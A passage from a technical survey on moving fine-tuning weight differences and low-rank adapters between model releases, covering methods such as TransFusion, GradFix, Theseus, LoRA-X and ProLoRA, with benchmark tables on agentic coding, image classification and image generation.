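*Cap Vector* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a weight difference can transfer skilled action, this time in robots. It uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. A training method called Spatial Forcing improves these models' spatial perception by aligning their image representations with those of a 3D model, but the extra objective slows training.

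Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice on a small set of tasks, once with Spatial Forcing and once without, and subtracted one result from the other:

γ = θ_spatial − θ_plain

Both runs learn the same tasks, so the subtraction should cancel the task-specific movements and leave the improved spatial sense. The result, γ, was then added to the pretrained model, which was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on new tasks.

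The main test applied γ from one simulated environment, LIBERO, to ten two-armed tasks in another, RoboTwin. Ordinary fine-tuning of the OpenVLA-OFT model gave an average success rate of 6.7%. Starting from the model with γ added gave 31.8%, close to the 33.1% from running Spatial Forcing directly on the new tasks. Success at one task, handing over a microphone, rose from 4% to 99%. Without that task, the averages are 7.0% and 24.3%. With another model, π0.5, the improvement was smaller, from 15.1% to 23.5%.

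The 31.8% came from a LIBERO donor set with ten tasks and one background, while a donor set with 90 tasks gave 9.4%. Song and colleagues suspect that the model could identify each task in the larger set by its distinctive objects and background, so the extra objective taught it less about space. Randomising the backgrounds within each task produced a better vector. The weight difference from agentic fine-tuning could have a similar weakness if the training tasks allowed shortcuts.

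Further training also weakened the skill, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. After 150,000 steps on LIBERO's long tasks, the model with γ succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for Spatial Forcing. Penalizing changes to the weights where γ was large raised the γ model's success rate to 94.8%.

The vector also worked outside simulation. Two independent groups used it on different robots, and in the hardest task, moving four test tubes in sequence, the success rate rose from 36% to 53%. But Song and colleagues always added γ to the pretrained model it came from and then trained on the target tasks. Their vector gives a model a better starting point for learning an action. An agentic transplant would need to do more than that if the recipient received no further training.

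### What base models can already do

Qin and colleagues also tested their six base models on tasks other than software repair. The models completed 12.5% to 26.7% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 14.6% to 29.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research with a search tool.

They also compared two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each behaviour occurred, except in the fourth row, which covers only attempts to recover from a failed test.

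| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Produced an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

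The base models usually edit files and run tests, but they are much worse at retrying after a failure and at finishing. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the base models had the adapted harness and a few borrowed opening steps, while the post-trained models used the ordinary harness. Still, it suggests that agentic post-training mainly makes an existing workflow more reliable. A transplant would therefore have to transfer persistence and judgement about when to stop, which BFCL and API-Bank hardly test.

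Newer releases may need even less from a transplant. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's mid-training on software repositories, code changes and agent records. Mid-training a Nemotron model on 500 billion tokens of this material raised its SWE-bench Verified score after identical supervised fine-tuning from 60.7% to 64.5%. An agentic difference from an older release could duplicate some of what such a base has already learned, just as an old Sinhala difference added nothing to Llama 3.1 Instruct.

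### Why short tests can overstate success

Small losses of reliability at each step compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 97% | 86% | 22% |

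If a transplant reduces per-step reliability from 98% to 97%, a five-step test with a couple of hundred queries could easily miss the loss. Over 50 steps, the same loss would reduce the number of successful runs by two-fifths.

A model can also score well on individual tool calls while making little progress on the task. In the model that Qin and colleagues followed through pretraining, 97% of tool calls were already valid before the stage that raised its score from 10% to 27%. The improvement came mostly from making more edits and running more tests, so a benchmark that checked only whether calls were valid would have shown almost none of it.

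But real steps aren't independent, and the table can be wrong in either direction. Agents can repair many of their mistakes. If 3% of steps go wrong but the agent repairs a third of its mistakes, the effective failure rate is 2% and success over 50 steps is 36%. If it repairs two-thirds, success rises to 61%. These repair rates are invented, but they are close to how often the base and post-trained Qwen models made a valid new edit after a failed test. A transplant could therefore preserve the accuracy of single calls but lose some of the ability to recover, and do much worse on long tasks than one would expect from its BFCL score.

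Other mistakes make further mistakes more likely. The model that invented "newapi" in the Instagram example made two more invalid calls after that. Qin and colleagues found that base models often repeated the same command, and their harness ended an attempt if this continued after one hint. Long attempts can also fail because they fill the model's context window, which a five-turn test can't reveal. Singhal and colleagues tested the Nemotron model, with a window of 256,000 tokens, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. They report that 4.1% of attempts failed this way without mid-training, and 0.6% with it.

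Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes average per-step reliability misleading. An agent that never erred on half of its tasks and was 96% reliable per step on the other half would average 98%, but it would complete 56% of 50-step tasks, well above the 36% in the table. Repeated attempts at the same bugs show how large these differences can be. The Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model fixes 34% of SWE-bench Verified bugs per attempt. If every bug were equally hard, eight attempts would fix about 97% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. The model actually fixed 56% of the 500 bugs at least once and 13% all eight times.

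Nobody can calculate a transplant's performance on long tasks from its score on short ones, and a score on one long benchmark isn't enough to establish general coding ability. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined public models tuned for SWE-bench. They far outperformed their base models on that benchmark, but generally did no better on separate tasks from the Django web framework or on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A weight difference taken from such a model would probably carry the same narrow skill.

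### The harness and the tool-call format

An agent learns the conventions of its harness along with the task, and the difference between its fine-tuned and base weights contains both. Singhal and colleagues took one Nemotron model with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training, gave both versions identical supervised fine-tuning, and tested them in six harnesses. The scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

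| Harness | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 63.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 61.1 |

The same weights score up to 17.6 points lower in one harness than in another, and someone testing a transplant could easily blame that loss on the new base model. Singhal and colleagues say that agent records from a single harness transfer poorly to others, so they used records from more than ten. Mid-training also reduced the differences between most harnesses, so the recipient's earlier training probably affects how well a transplant performs in a harness that its donor never used.

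The format of tool calls can matter even more. Qin and colleagues tested base models on 100 SWE-bench bugs, using different formats for the models' steps. The Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model fixed 4.3% when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.0% when it could write its reasoning as ordinary text and mark its commands with tags. MiMo-V2.5's base model went from 14.7% to 42.0%. These gains involved no change to the weights, so a transplant could appear to make a base model much more capable as an agent when it had only taught the model to write valid JSON. A fair comparison would test the unmodified base model in the format that suits it best.

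If the recipient is already an assistant, its own post-training may have taught it a different tool-call format from the donor's. Adding the donor's weight difference could then make the model mix the two formats and write calls that neither harness accepts. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it, but Chinese-LLaMA replied in English after receiving Meta's chat difference, which shows that the form of a donor's output can transfer along with its skills.

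Agents also come to favor particular tools. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained to research with text, received three new tools for examining images. On 100 questions about images, it averaged 24 web searches per question, compared with 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.1 for a general Qwen3 model, and it used the image tools less than either. If this habit is stored in the weight difference, a transplant would carry it to a new release, even one that understands images better than the donor.

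Replacing the harness as well doesn't necessarily help, because developers also tune harnesses to particular tasks. *VERSE* (2026), a method that improves a harness automatically, moved harnesses between software repair and Terminal-Bench. Before adaptation, a moved harness could do worse than a blank one, and one or two rounds of adaptation raised it to about the blank one's level.

Anyone testing an agentic transplant on a new release should start with the donor's own harness, prompt template and tools. If the transplant fails there, that suggests a problem with the weights. If it works there but fails in the new release's usual harness, the weight difference may be sound, and the remaining work is to translate between the donor's format and the new release's.

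## Realigning a weight difference when two models' weights do not correspond

Adding the weight difference directly to a new release can't be expected to work when the developer trained that release from a new random initialization, because weights at the same position in the two models' matrices no longer have the same function. Researchers have tried several ways of converting the difference before adding it, mostly on image classifiers.

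### Two networks that differ only in order

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the two hidden values, each multiplied by an output weight. In the donor below, the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Fine-tuning raises the donor's output for x = 1 from 3 to 5 by changing only the first output weight, so τ is +2 for that weight and zero for all the others. The recipient is the donor's base model with its two hidden units swapped.

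| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, base | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Donor, fine-tuned | 1, −1 | 5, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Recipient | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Recipient + τ | −1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recipient + reordered τ | −1, 1 | 1, 5 | 5 | 1 |

The donor's base and the recipient give the same output for every input, but adding the weight difference without realigning it puts the +2 on the wrong unit. As a result, the recipient doesn't learn the new answer for 1 and loses the correct answer for −1. Moving the +2 to the second position before adding it fixes both problems.

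For larger layers, a permutation matrix P describes the new order of the units. Changing the weights W₁ before the hidden layer to PW₁, and the weights W₂ after it to W₂Pᵀ, leaves the function unchanged. The weight difference must be reordered in the same way, so τ₁ becomes Pτ₁ and τ₂ becomes τ₂Pᵀ. This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry, and the order a training run ends in is a matter of chance. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 equivalent arrangements for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

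Two separately trained networks are not exact reorderings of each other, so one looks for the closest match. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find it. The most convenient compares only the weights, so it requires no data. Each row of the first weight matrix defines one hidden unit, and rows with similar numbers in the two networks probably belong to corresponding units. Later layers are harder to match because the order of the entries in a row depends on how the previous layer's units are ordered. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The method therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

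After this reordering, they could interpolate linearly between the weights of two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, without a loss barrier. On the larger ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed networks that no reordering can connect without a barrier, and they note that networks have other symmetries besides order. For example, one can often scale a layer up and the next one down without changing the function. They wanted to merge whole networks, so they didn't try to move a fine-tuning difference from one to the other.

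### Matching attention heads and units

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, applied the idea to weight differences and to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their method, TransFusion, needs the donor's two checkpoints and the recipient's weights, but no data. It has four steps:

1. **Match the attention heads.** An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices. Reordering a whole matrix freely could mix rows from different heads, which would change what the layer computes. TransFusion therefore pairs complete heads first. It compares the singular values of their slices, because these stay the same however the rows and columns are ordered. The distance between two heads is the gap between their lists of singular values, summed over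 the three matrices, and a standard assignment algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.
2. **Match the units.** Within each pair of heads, TransFusion reorders the units so that the dot product of the two sets of weights is as large as possible. It treats the feed-forward layers in the same way.
3. **Repair the residual connections.** A transformer block adds its input to its output through a shortcut. If the input and output now have different orders, the shortcut adds unrelated numbers, so TransFusion inserts a reordering step that brings the input into line.
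4. **Reorder and add the difference.** Let π stand for all these reorderings together. The new model is θ_recipient + λπ(τ), with λ = 1 in the main tests.

With the repaired shortcuts, the reordered donor computes exactly what it did before reordering. But the recipient keeps its ordinary shortcuts, so this guarantee doesn't extend to the transplant.

The main test used CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The donor and recipient had image encoders of the same shape but were pretrained on different data. The table gives the recipient's accuracy on four tasks and how many points each kind of transplant added or removed.

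| Task | Recipient alone | Plain addition | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.0 | −7.6 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 46.0 | −22.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.4 | −5.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Reordering prevents the damage that plain addition does, including damage to unrelated abilities. The plain EuroSAT difference lowered the recipient's score on ImageNet-R, a general image test, by 16 points, while the reordered one lowered it by 0.1. But the gains are small. The recipient reached only 54% on EuroSAT, while the fine-tuned donors scored well above 95% on every task except DTD (75%), so it received very little of the donor's skill. The reordered difference may do little harm simply because it has little effect.

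Keeping the heads in their original order reduced the EuroSAT gain from 5.0 to 2.2 points and the SVHN gain from 3.6 to 0.2. Rinaldi and colleagues also used ten labelled images per class to learn a separate scaling coefficient for each layer, which raised the SVHN gain to 10.5 points. Without reordering, the same procedure left the recipient 16 points worse than before.

A smaller test on language used CLIP's text encoders and four tasks with two possible answers each. The recipient, with the donor's final classifier attached, scored between 41% and 55%, about what guessing would give. TransFusion added 2.5 to 6.5 points. If the method did work on language models, it would be easy to reuse, because one matching between two base models works for every weight difference made from the donor's base.

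### Filtering out entries that point the wrong way

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* takes a different approach, called GradFix. It leaves every entry of τ where it is and deletes those that would raise the recipient's loss. To find them, it computes the recipient's gradient g on a few labelled examples of the task. For each weight i,

m_i = 1 if τ_i and −g_i have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

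θ_new = θ_recipient + λ(m ⊙ τ)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In the earlier two-weight example, adding τ = (0.2, 0.1) raised the loss by about 0.15 for a recipient with gradient (1, −0.5). The first entry points uphill, so GradFix deletes it. The remaining difference, (0, 0.1), lowers the loss by about 0.05.

The slope along the filtered difference can never be positive, because

g·(m ⊙ τ) = −Σ m_i |g_i| |τ_i| ≤ 0

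If the estimated signs are right, a small enough addition therefore cannot raise the loss to first order. The guarantee does not cover larger additions, where curvature matters, and the best values of λ in the experiments were between 0.1 and 0.7. In a later comparison by the same group, GradFix's accuracy fell from 54.5% at λ = 1 to 36.1% at λ = 2.

With only a few examples, one unusual image could dominate an average gradient. GradFix instead lets each example cast one vote on the sign for each weight and follows the majority. If every vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the paper proves that the majority of N votes is right with probability at least

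1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

For p = 0.6, the lower bound on the probability is only 63% with 50 examples and 18% with ten, below the 50% that random guessing would achieve. The true probabilities are higher, but the evidence for using so few examples comes from the experiments.

The table shows average accuracy over five image tasks for two sizes of CLIP encoder, and over five language tasks for T5, a family of text models from Google. GradFix used one labelled example per class for the image tasks and 50 per class for the language tasks.

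| Model | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 54.4 | 58.5 | 43.5 |
| Plain addition | 54.8 | 59.0 | 42.1 |
| One training step on the same examples | 59.9 | 65.9 | 42.3 |
| GradFix | 64.5 | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| Mask from the recipient's own fine-tuning | 85.7 | 88.2 | 65.9 |
| Recipient fine-tuned directly | 94.7 | 95.3 | 89.4 |

Plain addition does little harm here, although it lowered the SVHN score by 22 points in the TransFusion test. The two tests used different encoders, and here the researchers chose λ on a validation set, which would favour a small value whenever the weight difference doesn't help.

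GradFix gained 10 points on the smaller encoder from a single image per class. The donor's weight difference seems to contribute most of this gain, because applying the same mask to random numbers with the same average and spread gave only 54.8%. The filter also preserved the recipient's general ability, keeping accuracy on ImageNet-R within about half a point of its original 79.8%.

The comparison with ordinary training is less convincing. The baseline, which the paper calls few-shot fine-tuning, takes just one step at a fixed learning rate, while GradFix's λ was tuned on additional labelled data. Someone with the same images could train for more steps. With 50 images per class, even one step did slightly better than GradFix on the larger encoder (75.3% against 74.3%), so GradFix's advantage may be limited to cases with very few examples.

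The mask in the fifth row uses the signs of the recipient's own fine-tuning difference, which nobody who needed a transplant would have. For images, the large gap between this mask and GradFix suggests that most of the remaining loss comes from estimating the signs badly. The mask isn't a strict upper limit, though, since on SNLI, one of the language tasks, it scored 58.7% and GradFix scored 68.1%.

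The T5 experiment is the closest of the GradFix tests to adding a skill to a finished assistant, because the recipient, Flan-T5, had already been instruction-tuned. But Flan-T5 started near chance on all five tasks, so part of its 15-point gain may come from learning to give answers in the required format.

### Matching the effect on activations

Both TransFusion and GradFix need a donor and recipient with matrices of the same shape. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* introduces Theseus, a method that doesn't. Theseus measures how the weight difference changes a layer's outputs, then constructs a new difference that should have an equivalent effect in the recipient.

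The first step is to run the same examples through both base models and record the activations, the numbers that enter and leave each layer. Let H_in and H_out be tables of these numbers with one row per token, and let A be the donor and B the recipient. In the donor, the weight difference changes the layer's outputs by H_in,A τ_Aᵀ. This change can't be compared directly with one in the recipient if their outputs have different widths. Theseus therefore takes the dot product of the change at each token with the original output at every token. The result is a square table whose size depends only on the number of tokens, so the two models' tables are comparable. The objective is to choose τ_B to minimise

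‖H_in,A τ_Aᵀ H_out,Aᵀ − H_in,B τ_Bᵀ H_out,Bᵀ‖²

Many different τ_B fit a limited sample of tokens about equally well, and some have very large components in directions the sample doesn't cover. In one test, solving the objective directly from a single batch of 32 images cut the recipient's accuracy from 58.8% to 42.4%.

Theseus avoids this by allowing only conversions that preserve lengths and angles. For the inputs, it looks for the matrix T_in that brings the donor's activations closest to the recipient's:

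minimise ‖H_in,A T_in − H_in,B‖², subject to T_in T_inᵀ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. One multiplies H_in,Aᵀ by H_in,B, uses singular value decomposition to write the product as UΣVᵀ, and sets T_in = UVᵀ. The same calculation on the outputs gives T_out. The converted difference is then

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

The paper prints the transposes the other way round, but the matrix dimensions match only in the order given here. The formula solves an approximate version of the objective, in which the recipient's activations are rotated copies of the donor's.

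The weight difference from the first worked example had rows (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2). Suppose the donor represents something as the input (a, b), and a wider recipient represents it as (b, 0, a). T_in then has rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). If the outputs already match, the converted difference has rows (−0.1, 0, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0, 0.4). Both versions add 0.2a − 0.1b to the first output and 0.4a − 0.2b to the second. Reordering units is a special case of this conversion, which can also blend several units into one.

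Son and colleagues provide some evidence that real models differ roughly in this way. They compared two CLIP encoders of the same width with different pretraining data. The similarities between images were close to the same in both encoders, but the encoders' raw activations for the same image had almost no similarity until a rotation aligned them. Their method, BiCo, uses the same input conversion as Theseus but fits the output conversion to gradients instead of activations. This requires a backward pass through both models, and they report that it consistently works better.

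The next table gives average accuracy on eight image tasks. In the top row, Theseus had 20 images per class. In the others, it had 50 and 10 batches of 32 images. The last column gives the transplant's gain as a share of the gain from direct fine-tuning.

| Recipient compared with donor | Recipient alone | With Theseus | Fine-tuned directly | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different pretraining data | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
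| Wider | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| Wider and twice as deep | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 32% |

For the deeper recipient, the researchers first expanded the donor from 12 blocks to 24 by inserting the average of each pair of neighbouring blocks. They call this method deliberately naive, and the expanded donor scored only 17.9% even after fine-tuning. Surprisingly, its weight difference still raised the recipient's score by 6.6 points.

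The fine-tuned donors were much more accurate than the transplants, scoring 93.0% in the wider experiment and 93.2% in the deeper one, so a user who cared only about accuracy would do better to keep the old model. A transplant would make sense only if the new model had some other ability that the user needed, or as a starting point for further training.

For text, the researchers moved weight differences from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and tested them on five tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both with and without the transplant, they froze the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input text, and trained a new classification head, a small final layer that turns the encoder's output into a label.

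| Batches used to train the head | T5-Large | T5-Large with transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.9 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| 100 | 81.9 | 85.8 |

The result shows that the converted difference makes the encoder's output easier to classify, but not that a complete skill transfers without training. Although the transplant looks very effective compared with direct fine-tuning of T5-Large, which reached 87.9%, the new heads learned from labelled examples of the task, and the transplant's advantage shrinks from 22 points to 4 as the number of examples grows.

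Reusing the donor's head instead of training a new one gave accuracy between 53.0% and 58.8%, compared with 91.1% for direct fine-tuning. The untouched recipient scored 42.4%, but it had a randomly initialised head, so some of the improvement may come from the donor's head rather than the converted weight difference.

In the paper's only text-generation test, the researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5 to summarise news articles and moved the weight difference to T5 v1.1. They measured overlap with reference summaries using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. The best transplant raised the score from 0.105 to 0.144, which the paper reports as a 36.5% relative improvement. Direct fine-tuning reached about 0.28, so the transplant achieved only around a fifth of the gain from direct fine-tuning.

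### How far these tests are from an agent

| Method | Matrix shapes | Data | Gradients | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | Must match | None | None | CLIP image and text encoders |
| GradFix | Must match | A few labelled examples, and more to choose λ | One pass through the recipient | CLIP image encoders, T5 |
| Theseus | Widths can differ, and depths with a workaround | Task inputs, with labels only to choose λ | None | CLIP image encoders, T5 |

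On the eight image tasks with encoders of the same shape, plain addition averaged 60.6% and TransFusion 61.5%. With one image per class, GradFix reached 71.2% and Theseus 71.4%, and applying both gave 72.2%. With 20 images per class, Theseus alone was best. A modest amount of task data seems to help much more than carefully matching the weights. Theseus is also less sensitive to λ, scoring 71.2% at λ = 1 and 73.3% at λ = 2, so it can be used without a validation set. Filippo Rinaldi is the first author of all three papers, and the comparison uses his group's code, so independent tests would be useful.

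An image classifier processes its input once and picks from a fixed list of labels, so its activations can be somewhat wrong without changing the top label. In an agent that writes thousands of tokens, small errors can compound. Of the tests described here, summarisation is the closest to this situation, and it gave a smaller share of the possible gain than the image tests did with Theseus.

These methods would also have to accommodate some features of current language models. Llama and Qwen models represent word order by rotating fixed pairs of units inside each attention head, at a different speed for each pair. TransFusion reorders units freely within a head, which would break up those pairs. In many of these models, several query heads also share one key head and one value head, so the query heads can't be matched one by one.

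Theseus has a different problem when the recipient model has a new vocabulary. It compares activations token by token, but two vocabularies can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the rows of the two activation tables don't line up. Theseus solves a similar problem for images of different resolutions by interpolating between positions in the image. It is less clear how to interpolate between two words or two parts of a tool call.

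The data are also harder to supply for an agent. One labelled example for GradFix is an image and its class, while the nearest equivalent for an agent is probably a complete record of a successful task. The gradient from that record would favour imitating it, which is a different objective from the reward in reinforcement learning. A filter built from such gradients might delete parts of a weight difference learned through reinforcement learning that help the agent recover from mistakes, especially if the recorded runs contain few mistakes.

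A brief search in October 2026 found no test of these methods on a large generative language model, though one may exist. The experiments on CLIP and T5 show that part of a skill can survive conversion between separately pretrained models. They don't measure how much of an agent's ability would survive, but the drop from 91% to 59% on simple language tasks with a reused head is a reason to expect large losses.

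## Converting a low-rank adapter for another model without training

Most people who fine-tune on a small budget would be moving an adapter, rather than a full weight difference, to a new model release. LoRA-X, ProLoRA and Cross-LoRA, all from 2025, convert adapters using only the weights of the two base models. Unlike GradFix and Theseus, they need no examples of the task.

### Why the file doesn't simply load

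Like a full weight difference, an adapter needs a recipient with the same number of layers and matrix shapes. If the donor's layers take inputs of 2,048 numbers, every row of A has 2,048 entries, so A can't multiply an input of 3,072 numbers.

An adapter that fits a new base model can still fail because the model's layers receive different activations, as *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also notes. When Chen and colleagues copied their film-tagging adapters to the refreshed Qwen3-4B, 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong, though average accuracy fell by only 7 points. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached adapters trained on Llama 3.1 8B to further-pretrained versions of that model, and the results depended on how the extra pretraining had changed it.

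### Projection and substitution

All three methods apply singular value decomposition to the base models' own matrices. For a matrix W_t in the recipient,

W_t = U_t Σ_t V_tᵀ

The columns of V_t are its input directions, the columns of U_t are its output directions, and Σ_t holds the strengths. The donor's matrix W_s has its own U_s and V_s. One can describe the adapter's weight change ΔW_s in the donor's directions with a table of coefficients:

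C = U_sᵀ ΔW_s V_s

The entry in row j and column k is how strongly the adapter maps the donor's kth input direction to its jth output direction. The remaining step is to express the change in the recipient's directions.

If the two matrices have the same shape, one way is to project the adapter onto the recipient's directions:

ΔW_t = U_tU_tᵀ ΔW_s V_tV_tᵀ

Multiplying by U_tU_tᵀ keeps the part of the adapter's output that lies along the recipient's output directions and removes the rest. V_tV_tᵀ does the same for the input. For example, if ΔW_s is a 2×2 matrix of ones and only the first axis is kept on each side, the top-left entry stays 1 and the other three become 0.

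| Matrix | First row | Second row | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW_s | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| After projecting the outputs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| After projecting the inputs too | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The result's squared size is a quarter of the original's. Keeping every direction of a square matrix instead makes U_tU_tᵀ and V_tV_tᵀ both equal the identity matrix, so the formula copies the adapter unchanged.

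Projection discards parts of an adapter, but it doesn't look for the recipient's corresponding units. Another way is to substitute the recipient's directions for the donor's and keep the coefficients:

ΔW_t = U_t C V_tᵀ

This also works when the shapes differ. The earlier network with two swapped hidden units illustrates the two formulas. The donor's output weights were (3, 1), the recipient's were (1, 3), and fine-tuning had added (2, 0) to the donor's.

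| Change to the recipient's output weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Projection: (0.2, 0.6) | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Substitution: (0.6, 1.8) | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Correct reordering: (0, 2) | 5 | 1 |

Substitution comes close here because the recipient is an exact rearrangement of the donor, so their strongest directions correspond. In separately trained models, the donor's 40th strongest direction may have a different function from the recipient's 40th, and directions of nearly equal strength can swap ranks. The signs are also arbitrary, because reversing an input direction together with its output direction leaves the base matrix unchanged. But this reversal flips the sign of every coefficient in C that links the pair to another.

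### LoRA-X and ProLoRA

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, limit the loss from projection by restricting the adapter while it trains. They freeze the donor's 320 strongest directions in each matrix and train only a change in their strengths:

ΔW_s = U_s ΔΣ_s V_sᵀ

ΔΣ_s is diagonal, so the adapter can amplify or weaken features the donor already has but can't add new ones. It takes up 0.16 megabytes, compared with 34 for an ordinary rank-32 adapter. Before porting the adapter, the method measures how much the directions of each pair of donor and recipient modules overlap, and skips or re-pairs modules with little overlap. Existing agentic adapters don't have this diagonal form, so a developer would have to train the skill again in that form before porting it.

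The main tests move drawing styles between versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For a "blue fire" style, the ported adapter scored 0.307 on a measure of image quality and fit to the prompt, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained directly on the recipient. An ordinary rank-32 adapter scored 0.315 when trained directly but 0.247 after projection. The recipient scores 0.238 with no adapter, so projection removed nearly all of the benefit. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also tried the substitution formula, which gives the recipient's directions the donor's strength changes in order of rank, and it scored only 0.124. With a different pair of models, substitution was only slightly worse than projection.

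The same group developed ProLoRA for ordinary adapters. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, split the adapter into a part inside the donor's directions and a part outside them, which they call the null space component. They project the inside part onto the recipient's directions and the outside part onto whatever lies outside those:

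ΔW_t = U_tU_tᵀ ΔW_in V_tV_tᵀ + (I − U_tU_tᵀ) ΔW_out (I − V_tV_tᵀ)

If the donor's main direction in the matrix of ones is also the first axis, the second term restores the bottom-right entry, and half of the squared size survives. The formula drops the other two entries because each links an inside direction to an outside one. If a matrix has full rank, it has no outside directions on at least one side, so the second term is zero. The LoRA-X code projects A and B separately, which would preserve more, and ProLoRA probably does the same.

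ProLoRA's experiments have better controls than most in this field. One experiment transferred an origami-style adapter from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. The table gives the stylistic distance between the resulting images and those from an adapter trained directly on SSD-1B. Lower distances are better.

| Adapter on SSD-1B | Distance |
|---|---|
| ProLoRA | 0.025 |
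| Inside part only | 0.134 |
| Outside part only | 0.212 |
| Copied, with modules matched by similarity | 0.166 |
| Copied, without matching | 0.197 |
| None | 0.239 |

ProLoRA removed 90% of the distance, compared with 31% for matched copying. It was less effective in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, where it removed between 27% and 68% across three styles and two recipient models.

The distance is a useful check on the quality score, which can mislead. On SSD-1B, LoRA-X's ported origami adapter scored 0.270 and the directly trained one scored 0.244, and Farhadzadeh and colleagues count the ported adapter's higher score as better performance. But SSD-1B scores 0.271 with no adapter, so a high score doesn't show that the style transferred.

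They also ported adapters through an intermediate model, as someone might when moving an adapter from one release to the next. For the origami style, the distance rose from 0.0025 to 0.0045, while for two other styles it barely changed. Porting from the original adapter each time would keep these errors from accumulating.

The only language tests of LoRA-X and ProLoRA use two checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 3 trillion and 2.5 trillion tokens. ProLoRA matched direct training on two writing tasks, but copying the adapter unchanged came close. On dialogue summaries, the overlap with reference texts was 0.283 for both the trained and ported adapters, and 0.262 for the copied one. The tests don't include a score for the recipient model without an adapter, so we can't tell how much of the 0.283 came from the adapter.

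*Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) independently tested ProLoRA on a video generator, and both adapters it tried lost a substantial amount of their style. The paper proposes a competing method, and video differs from still images, but the result suggests that ProLoRA's success depends on the pair of models. *DART* (2026), a later method for video adapters, evaluates output quality separately from the adapter's effect, which guards against misleading scores like the one for the origami style.

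### Cross-LoRA and different language model families

Farhadzadeh and colleagues found much less overlap between different families of image generators than within one, and describe porting between families as an open challenge. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, attempted it with language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their procedure has four steps for each matrix in the adapter:

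1. Find the recipient's matrix with the same name, such as the query matrix of layer 10. Skip it if there is none.
2. Compute the 320 strongest directions of the donor's and recipient's matrices.
3. Find the linear maps P_U and P_V that bring the donor's directions closest to the recipient's, by minimising ‖P_U U_s − U_t‖² and ‖P_V V_s − V_t‖².
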